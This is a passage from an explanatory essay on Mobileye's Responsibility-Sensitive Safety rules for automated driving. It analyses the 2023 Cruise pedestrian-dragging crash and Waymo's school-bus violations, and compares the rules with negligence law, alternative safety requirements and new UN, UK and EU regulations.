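|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk against the signal | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane and moves into the next one | 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | A Nissan in that lane hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) ahead | 18.4 mph |
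| −0.25 | The Cruise car commands steering and braking | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her | 18.6 mph |
| +1.78 | The Cruise car stops, with her underneath | 0 |
| +1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet | up to 7.7 mph |
| +8.8 | It stops for good | 0 |

The crash happened at night, but the pedestrian was in clear view of the car's sensors throughout her approach. The limit was 25 mph.

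**While she crossed its lane**, the car more than doubled its speed, because its software predicted that she would be gone before the car arrived. Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down or otherwise take care when they approach a pedestrian in a crosswalk. RSS would have allowed the car to accelerate because it had room to stop. Judging by the reported speeds, it was roughly 17 metres or more from the crosswalk when she left its lane, and with the example values it needed about 7 metres to stop from 13.5 mph.

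**When the pedestrian stopped in the next lane**, oncoming traffic was blocking her way and the Nissan was coming towards her. The Cruise car had predicted paths for both that were consistent with a collision, but its software did not account for a collision between them. RSS would not have done so either, because its "star-shape" calculation compares the ego car with the Nissan and with the pedestrian, but never the Nissan with the pedestrian. RSS therefore does not require the ego car to respond to a crash about to happen in the next lane. Exponent thought that at least some human drivers would have braked or taken evasive action.

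Exponent found that braking when she entered the car's lane again would have prevented any contact, even allowing for the delay in the brakes. The car did not begin to brake hard until after it had hit her.

It is unclear what RSS required at that moment. With the example values, the car needed 12.3 metres to stop and had only 6.6, so RSS would not hold it responsible if the car had priority. If the car had accelerated for 0.3 seconds at the maximum rate RSS allows, then braked at 4 m/s², it would have hit her at about 15 mph.

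The evasive clause requires more, since immediate braking at 8 m/s² would have stopped the car in just over 4 metres. But the clause applies only if the other road user has failed to respond properly, a condition that was not written for someone who cannot control where she is going. If the danger began when she entered the lane, and RSS gives her the half-second response time that Mobileye assumes for pedestrians, her failure comes when the car is about 2.4 metres away, too close to stop in time. If being thrown across the road instead counts as breaking RSS's limits on a pedestrian's acceleration, the car's duty to evade begins immediately.

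Responsibility is just as uncertain. According to the Quinn Emanuel report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, the police found the Nissan's driver "most at fault". They also cited the pedestrian for a traffic violation. Under RSS, the Nissan's driver is responsible for the first collision but took no part in the second. The second collision may therefore have no responsible party, like the motorway crash into a stationary car.

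The car stopped, waited a twentieth of a second and moved off again. Its software had mistaken the impact for a side collision and was trying to reach a "minimal risk condition", in this case by pulling over. The woman's feet and lower legs were in view of a side camera throughout, but the software did not recognise them. The car cut the manoeuvre short only because her body had made a wheel spin. Otherwise, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

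If the car had known where she was, RSS would have forbidden this movement, because a stationary car may not start to drive in a dangerous situation. The immediate failure was therefore in perception. But even if the car had known and moved anyway, it would not clearly be "responsible" for the injuries from the dragging, because responsibility in RSS depends on what road users did before the collision.

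Cruise's response also came to focus mainly on who had started the crash. Its leaders knew about the dragging by the next morning, and more than 100 employees knew before the company met with officials that day. Early news stories had left out the Nissan, and the company concentrated on correcting them. One executive wanted regulators to see a short clip first to "establish clear fault of human driver". The video that Cruise showed to journalists ended before its own car hit the woman.

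Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise meant to mislead regulators. Many staff who attended the meetings said they had played the full video, and the law firm concluded that they had at least tried to. But they did not mention the dragging in their first meetings with regulators, and connection problems may have kept some officials from seeing the video. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's permit to run driverless cars. Cruise was right about who had started the crash, but its car had also injured the woman, partly by dragging her, which had nothing to do with the Nissan.

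### Danger without contact

A car can also put people at risk without touching anyone. US drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo cars drove past stopped buses in Atlanta and Austin, and the company recalled its software in December 2025. Waymo reported no collisions in its filing, according to The Machine Record's page on the recall.

The fix does not seem to have been enough. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether it had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Most of the incidents under review happened after the date Waymo gave for the new software being fully in place.

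A car can pass a stopped school bus without hitting anyone or breaking any RSS limit. The law makes drivers stop because children often cross in front of the bus, where passing drivers can't see them. For RSS to cover this case, a regulator would have to switch off its assumption about hidden pedestrians around school buses, and the car would have to recognise the bus's signals.

The RSS formulas omit other dangers entirely. Koopman (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, told a US congressional committee that driverless robotaxis had run over fire hoses in use, dragged downed power lines along a street and stopped where they blocked emergency vehicles. A car that stops in front of a fire engine satisfies the basic RSS limits for as long as it stays there. The people waiting for the fire engine are not road users near the car, so RSS does not calculate a safe distance or a proper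 response for them.

Crash statistics miss much of this too. To match police data, Waymo's comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if someone alleges that the car contributed. If a robotaxi stopped abruptly and a cyclist swerved round it into the path of a lorry, the comparison would not include the cyclist's injuries.

Koopman asked Congress for reporting rules that would fill part of the gap. Companies would report injuries and deaths regardless of who contributed to them, as well as every moving traffic violation and every hard-braking event. They would also report each time a car blocked a lane for more than 60 seconds after a safety stop.

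## Deciding whether a guarantee of not being at fault is enough

Courts decide whether a driver is liable for a crash by asking whether the driver took reasonable care, so a careful driver can be in a collision without being liable. RSS takes the same approach, which makes it enforceable. An inspector can test whether a car keeps certain distances and brakes at a certain rate, and an investigator can check again after a crash. A regulator could enforce a rule that cars never collide only by banning all cars.

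Dagan (2019), a Mobileye executive, points out that crashes would still happen if everybody obeyed ordinary traffic law, because dashed lines and give-way signs leave drivers to settle among themselves who goes first. Rules that settled every such encounter would need traffic lights at every junction and solid lines between all lanes. Drivers instead rely on an unwritten understanding about keeping a safe distance and yielding, which Dagan calls a social contract. This contract is vague, and proving that someone broke it takes a detailed reconstruction, whereas RSS defines safe distance and yielding with numbers.

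This is a strong argument for giving cars duties they can always meet, but RSS may still give them too few.

### Comparing RSS with negligence law

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues present RSS as an interpretation of the duty of care, so negligence law is the natural comparison. Broadly, drivers are negligent if their failure to take reasonable care causes foreseeable harm.

Foreseeable harm includes harm that starts with someone else's mistake. In the British case *London Passenger Transport Board v Upson* (1949), about a pedestrian hit by a bus, Lord Uthwatt wrote that drivers need not anticipate every kind of folly, but may not ignore what experience teaches about the common kinds. RSS likewise limits what the car must anticipate, through its reasonable assumptions, and makes the car respond to some mistakes, through its evasive clause. But the clause applies only after another road user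 has failed to respond properly. A careful driver who sees someone walking towards the kerb while looking at a phone slows down before that person has broken any rule, which RSS allows but doesn't require.

The law also expects less of children than of adults. Under RSS, a child who runs into a car's path from beyond the safe distance and fails to stop is responsible, but a court would ask whether the driver should have expected a child to do that.

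Courts in Britain and most US states can divide fault between the parties and reduce the compensation accordingly. Under RSS, two road users can both be responsible for the same collision, but they can't have different shares of the fault. In the case where the ego car pulls out of a side road and a driver with priority reacts too slowly, a court might put a third of the fault on the ego car. Under RSS it has none, so a company that tracked only RSS responsibility would record no event.

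A driver can also contribute to a crash between two other cars. RSS has no rule about this, because it compares the self-driving car with one other road user at a time. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas give the example of a car that brakes repeatedly, which makes the driver behind brake too, until a third car runs into the second. In their logic, declining to refrain from an act is the same as doing it, so a rule that lets a car do the former lets it facilitate a crash.

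The formal result doesn't cover the example, because repeated braking makes a crash more likely but not certain, so the braking driver doesn't count as "seeing to" the crash. But the example supports the point even without the logic, since a court could hold the driver partly at fault, while RSS requires only that the driver brake no harder than the agreed maximum.

RSS is stricter than negligence law in one respect. A tailgater who never hits anyone owes no compensation, but breaks RSS for as long as the gap is too short. A car can also use RSS to decide what to do next, whereas a court rules years later on the facts of one case. Compliance with RSS is therefore useful evidence of reasonable care, but a court could accept that a car complied and still find the company negligent.

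### Blame and loss

In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), the engineer Koopman and the law professor Widen question whether safety should depend on fault. They start from the definitions in industry standards. ISO 26262, the main standard for failures in car electronics, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and covers hazards caused by malfunctions. It rests on the implicit assumption that a car is safe if it does exactly what its designers intended. A companion standard, ISO 21448, adds hazards from incomplete specifications and the limits of sensors, but it still deals mainly with crashes.

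Robotaxis in San Francisco exposed the weakness of these definitions. The fire department reported 74 cases of interference with its work, some caused by cars that had stopped to avoid the risk of a crash. Nobody definitively showed that these delays had injured anyone, but they put people at risk.

Koopman and Widen propose to define safety as meeting a set of constraints that come from everyone the system affects. They count any adverse outcome as a loss, including property damage and harm to society, no matter who is to blame. One constraint would be the usual requirement that the overall risk is low enough. Others would limit how the risk is distributed among people. They imagine an automated system that halves road deaths but doubles the number of pedestrians killed. It would pass a test based on total deaths, but many people would reject it.

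A constraint can also require cars to obey the law. The US regulator oversaw a recall of a driving system that its maker had programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. RSS limits would allow this at a junction that appeared empty. Even if a study found that rolling stops led to fewer rear-end crashes, Koopman and Widen think people would still regard the driving system as an unreasonable risk, and the company could face a negligence claim if a car ignored a stop sign and hit a pedestrian it had failed to detect.

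Like Koopman and Widen's approach, RSS defines safe driving by constraints instead of an overall score. The two differ in what the constraints cover and who may propose them. Some of Koopman and Widen's constraints would be easy to write as rules for a car, such as leaving the travel lanes when a fire engine with its siren on is nearby, even if the car's software detects no risk of a collision.

But their definition does not ensure that a car can meet all the constraints at once. If another car is alongside, the duty to make way for the fire engine may conflict with the RSS limit on sideways movement. Koopman and Widen also want to include legal requirements that courts have yet to establish, which no designer can verify in advance. They are right that an account of safety should count every loss, but a car choosing its next action still needs a smaller set of compatible duties. A new duty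 can be added to that set if it applies only when the car can fulfil it without breaking the others.

### What a proof about cars can claim

David Manheim, who researches risks from AI, used RSS to argue that mathematical proof can help make physical machines safe. Manheim proposed building the guarantee in layers. The car would run on an operating-system core with proved properties, engineers would measure how often its sensors fail, and a verified monitor would keep an unverified AI driver within the RSS limits. Manheim wrote that if other cars obeyed the law, or all cars followed the rules, cars built this way would have accidents only when their sensors were wrong.

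Oliver Habryka objected that this was plainly false, because the road could be slippery, the software could misread the road's layout, and pedestrians don't follow RSS. He accepted that the original paper proves some things, but only about a very simplified world. Habryka thought Manheim had skipped the main question in the debate about provably safe AI, which is whether such proofs carry over to real roads.

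Manheim then changed "have accidents" to "cause accidents" and added exceptions, such as lightning strikes and pedestrians who jump out. Manheim thought safe driving had always meant not causing harm. A machine that had to prevent all harm, including harm from other people's recklessness, would need to control everyone.

Habryka was right about the original sentence, because cars that all obey RSS can still hit a pedestrian who doesn't. Habryka's early complaint that RSS does not mention pedestrians was wrong, but the original sentence is still false because the no-collision theorem requires pedestrians to comply too.

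The correction helps less than it seems to. A compliant car causes no accidents by definition if "cause" means "be responsible under RSS", but in the ordinary sense it can help to cause one, for instance by passing a school too fast to stop for a hidden child. Even the corrected sentence is too strong, because a car on ice can have perfect sensors and still be unable to brake as hard as RSS requires. Manheim left such failures to conventional engineering analysis, which is reasonable but means that the guarantee depends on brakes and tyres as well as sensors.

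A car that ignored the evasive rule could be responsible for a collision, though Manheim also suggested that the not-at-fault guarantee doesn't generally need this rule. Leaving it out would make the proof easier only by removing some of the protection.

Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, objected more broadly that a car can act cautiously only if it can detect its own uncertainty, and that no method guarantees a perception system will recognise something unlike anything in its training data. The same problem affects prediction, because toddlers, kangaroos and riders of newly invented scooters all move in their own ways. Dietterich concluded that nobody can prove safety in an open world. Manheim agreed with the general claim but thought the narrower goal of a car that doesn't cause accidents was still achievable.

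Dietterich's objection rules out any unconditional proof of safety, including a proof that a car will never cause an accident. A conditional proof is still possible, and it is useful because engineers can see from it which assumptions to test and monitor. Dietterich suggested renaming the field "provable safety modulo assumptions", a phrase Manheim adopted, and measuring progress by how far researchers can reduce the assumptions.

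That is a good measure for ice and sensor errors, but it would miss duties that the rule leaves out. Even if every assumption in RSS were true, the car would have no duty to keep out of a fire engine's way unless somebody changed the rule.

### Who writes the definition of fault

RSS exposes people who have never heard of it to dangers that its assumptions leave out, and it gives them duties. A pedestrian cannot know how quickly Mobileye's cars may assume people will set off, or when running into the road would make the pedestrian responsible for a collision.

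One answer is Dagan's argument from a social contract, in which drivers follow unwritten rules because everyone is better off when they do, and RSS only makes those rules precise. With support from regulators, it might become "a formal, enforceable and binding contract". But making a custom precise means choosing between versions of it. People agree that drivers should be careful near parked cars, but this doesn't tell us whether they would accept a speed of 7 km/h or 30 km/h.

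Nobody individually agrees to traffic law either. It binds people because a legislature adopts it in public, courts interpret it, and voters can have it changed. RSS could gain the same authority if a public body chose its parameter values after hearing from the people who would bear the risk. Its explicit numbers would help, because residents can object to a stated assumption that no child will step out on their street much more easily than to a preference buried in a neural network. Young children cannot take part in such a decision or reliably follow the resulting rules, so their protection should depend mainly on limits on the car.

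Mobileye has a conflict of interest because it sells driving systems, wrote the current rule for deciding when they are at fault, and judges its own planning software by that rule. The company has also proposed an industry "safety seal" that would protect carmakers from liability it considers unwarranted. Dagan's article promotes an RSS-based product for human drivers as an alternative to cities' speed limits, speed bumps and barriers, which Dagan considers costly and of doubtful benefit.

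Anyone can check the algebra in the formulas, so this matters mainly for the choices that algebra can't settle, such as what a car may assume about hidden pedestrians. The final version of the original paper is more lenient to the car on that point than the earlier version, whatever the reason for the change.

In *Certifiable Safety Techniques in Mobile Robots*, Strawn and Sokol (2023) argue that regulation should first establish who defines safety and for whom, since developers deciding alone might not build systems that are safe for everyone. Koopman and Widen add that companies that mainly aim to comply have a strong incentive to choose the cheapest interpretation of a definition. Both points favour letting companies propose rules like RSS while a public body decides what counts as fault.

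### Other requirements that a car could meet

RSS is not the only alternative to "never collide". Roboticists use the term *passive safety* for the requirement that a robot be at rest before any collision happens. (In the car industry, the same term refers to seat belts and airbags.) Suppose a child could appear at a distance g from the side of the car and run towards its path at speed w. The car has g/w seconds to stop. If it takes ρ seconds to respond and then brakes at a rate β, its speed v must satisfy

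v ≤ β(g/w − ρ)

If a child runs at 10 km/h and the car responds in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s², the limit is about 2 km/h when the car passes 1 metre from a row of parked vehicles. At 3 metres, it is 22 km/h.

On a motorway, passive safety has the same problem as "never collide". A neighbouring car 1 metre away that drifts over at 1 m/s arrives in one second, but a car travelling at 30 m/s needs about four seconds to stop. Passive safety is feasible there only if the car may assume that its neighbours stay in their lanes. The requirement also doesn't restrict where the car stops, so a car standing in the fast lane satisfies it. A stronger version requires the car to leave others enough time to stop as well.

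Pek, Althoff and colleagues (2020) proposed that a car always keep a *verified stopping path*. Before the car starts the next part of its plan, a program calculates every place that other road users could reach without breaking the traffic rules. It then looks for a path that avoids all those places, follows the new plan for a moment and ends in a safe stop. The car proceeds only if the program finds such a path, and otherwise follows the stopping path it verified earlier, so a car that starts with a verified path always has one. The researchers tested this on recordings of critical situations in real city traffic, and the car carried out only safe manoeuvres even when its main planner ignored other road users.

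This method checks a complete path, including the steering, against all road users at once. It therefore avoids the conflicts between duties to different neighbours that RSS has to rule out, but it needs more computation. It still guarantees only that the car won't be at fault, because a road user who breaks the traffic rules can turn up somewhere the calculation excluded. The program can stop relying on a rule once it detects a violation, but by then the car may no longer have a safe path.

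Another approach is to *rank the rules*, so that the car breaks the least important one when it can't obey them all. Each rule comes with a measure of how badly a plan breaks it. The car compares its available plans on the most important rule and uses the next rule only to decide between plans that do equally well. It can always choose a plan, because some plan is always the least bad. If avoiding injury to pedestrians ranked above avoiding damage to cars, the ego car would scrape the neighbouring car, which RSS forbids, to avoid hitting a person in the road.

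The drawback is that the car is not guaranteed to obey any single rule. Checking its choice also requires predicting the results of the alternatives, which raises Shashua's objection to estimating severity.

| Requirement | What it guarantees | What it assumes | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSS | The ego car carries out its proper response | Limits on others' behaviour, a safe start, correct sensing and sufficient grip | Impact speed, many hidden pedestrians and harm without contact |
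| Passive safety | The ego car is at rest before any collision | Limits on how fast others can arrive, including those out of sight | Being hit while stationary, and the dangers of stopping in a bad place |
| Verified stopping path | The ego car can always reach a stop without hitting anyone who obeys the traffic rules | Correct traffic rules, bounded sensor errors and an accurate model of the car | Collisions with people who break the rules |
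| Ranked rules | The ego car never breaks a more important rule for the sake of a lesser one | A ranking that people accept and good predictions of each plan's results | Any promise that a particular rule will hold |

An engineer can combine these requirements, for instance by using RSS to set the limits in ordinary traffic and a short ranking to choose what the car does when it can't avoid a collision.

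### Adding a duty to reduce impact speed

When braking at the required minimum would not prevent a predicted collision, RSS could require the ego car to choose, from the actions that its basic limits allow, the one with the lowest predicted impact speed. The car could therefore obey this new duty whenever it can obey the basic limits. It wouldn't need to know whether the collision is avoidable, because braking harder is right in both cases.

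If a car travelling at 50 km/h starts braking 10 metres from a person, braking at 8 m/s² instead of 4 m/s² cuts the impact speed from 38 to 21 km/h and the impact energy by more than two thirds.

When several people are at risk, a separate duty to minimise the impact on each of them could require contradictory actions, as the evasive clause does with two offenders. A single duty that ranks them avoids this, for example by considering people outside vehicles first. Shashua's objection to comparing severity is weak if the duty covers only braking, because the car stays on its path and doesn't select a new victim, and drivers behind must already allow for braking up to the permitted maximum. False alarms would do more harm, though, since the car would brake harder for an object that wasn't there.

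Harder braking does little for a child who appears from behind a parked car, because the car has hardly any time to brake. A limit on the speed beforehand would help more. If c is the highest impact speed that a regulator will accept, the formula for passive safety becomes

v ≤ c + β(g/w − ρ)

| Gap to the parked cars | Speed limit if the car must stop before impact | Speed limit if c is 20 km/h |
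|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 2 km/h | 22 km/h |
| 2 m | 12 km/h | 32 km/h |
| 3 m | 22 km/h | 42 km/h |

This is another upper limit on speed, so it doesn't conflict with the others as long as the car sees the parked vehicles early enough to slow down gently. It would rule out some of the most dangerous driving that RSS now allows without making traffic extremely slow. The drawback is political, because a public body would have to state that it accepts a car hitting a child at 20 km/h. RSS requires no such statement only because it sets no limit on impact speed.

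### What regulators now require

Regulators have chosen broader standards than RSS. On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). It adopted two instruments, a global technical regulation and UN Regulation 185 (GlobalAutoRegs), because countries take part under different agreements (FIA, *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, 2026).

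According to UN News (2026), manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. They also need an audited safety management system, credible tests, a data recorder and continuous monitoring once the cars are on the road. The monitoring partly answers Dietterich's objection, because it can reveal dangers that nobody assumed or specified.

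The rules don't set a single passing score. Their central requirement is a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured argument, based on evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. A proof that a car complies with RSS could form part of that argument, alongside evidence about everything the proof doesn't cover.

Autonomous Vehicle International reported that the rules would take effect about a month after adoption, while the British government expected early 2027. The later date is more plausible for Regulation 185, because countries have six months to object to a new UN regulation.

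Britain is writing its own principles under a 2024 law. The government's consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026), proposes that self-driving cars be as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, the benchmark for human drivers in British law. The government expects this benchmark to exclude the drunk and distracted drivers who lower the average. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and BIBA (2026), the insurance brokers' association, expects the principles to go before Parliament in 2027.

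An alternative from the Law Commissions, the official bodies that review British law, was much closer to RSS. It would have required a car to be as safe as a human driver who does not cause a "fault accident". In one sense, this is more demanding, because even careful drivers occasionally cause an accident. But it sets no requirement for how well the car copes with other people's mistakes.

Under the draft British principles, cars should anticipate hazards, obey traffic law, cooperate with the emergency services and try to minimise harm when something goes wrong. They should also avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group, which would rule out Koopman and Widen's hypothetical system that saves lives overall but kills more pedestrians.

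These duties cover many of the gaps in RSS, but they are much harder to check. People in the government's public workshops often found "careful and competent" somewhat ambiguous. The government also rejected a numerical safety target for now, because early fleets will be too small to show whether they meet it. Mobileye looked for a formal rule because of the same difficulty with test mileage. Britain's approach is to assess the cars' behaviour before approval, drawing on the framework that examiners use for human drivers, and to monitor the cars afterwards.

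The EU's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles use a different test: whether a collision was reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Regulators can apply it by simulating a skilled driver in the same situation, but the result depends on how quickly that driver is assumed to react and how hard they brake. The Joint Research Centre compared RSS with other driver models to address this problem. Under this test, another driver's mistake does not excuse the car if a skilled driver would have avoided the crash. RSS gives the same result only when its evasive clause applies.
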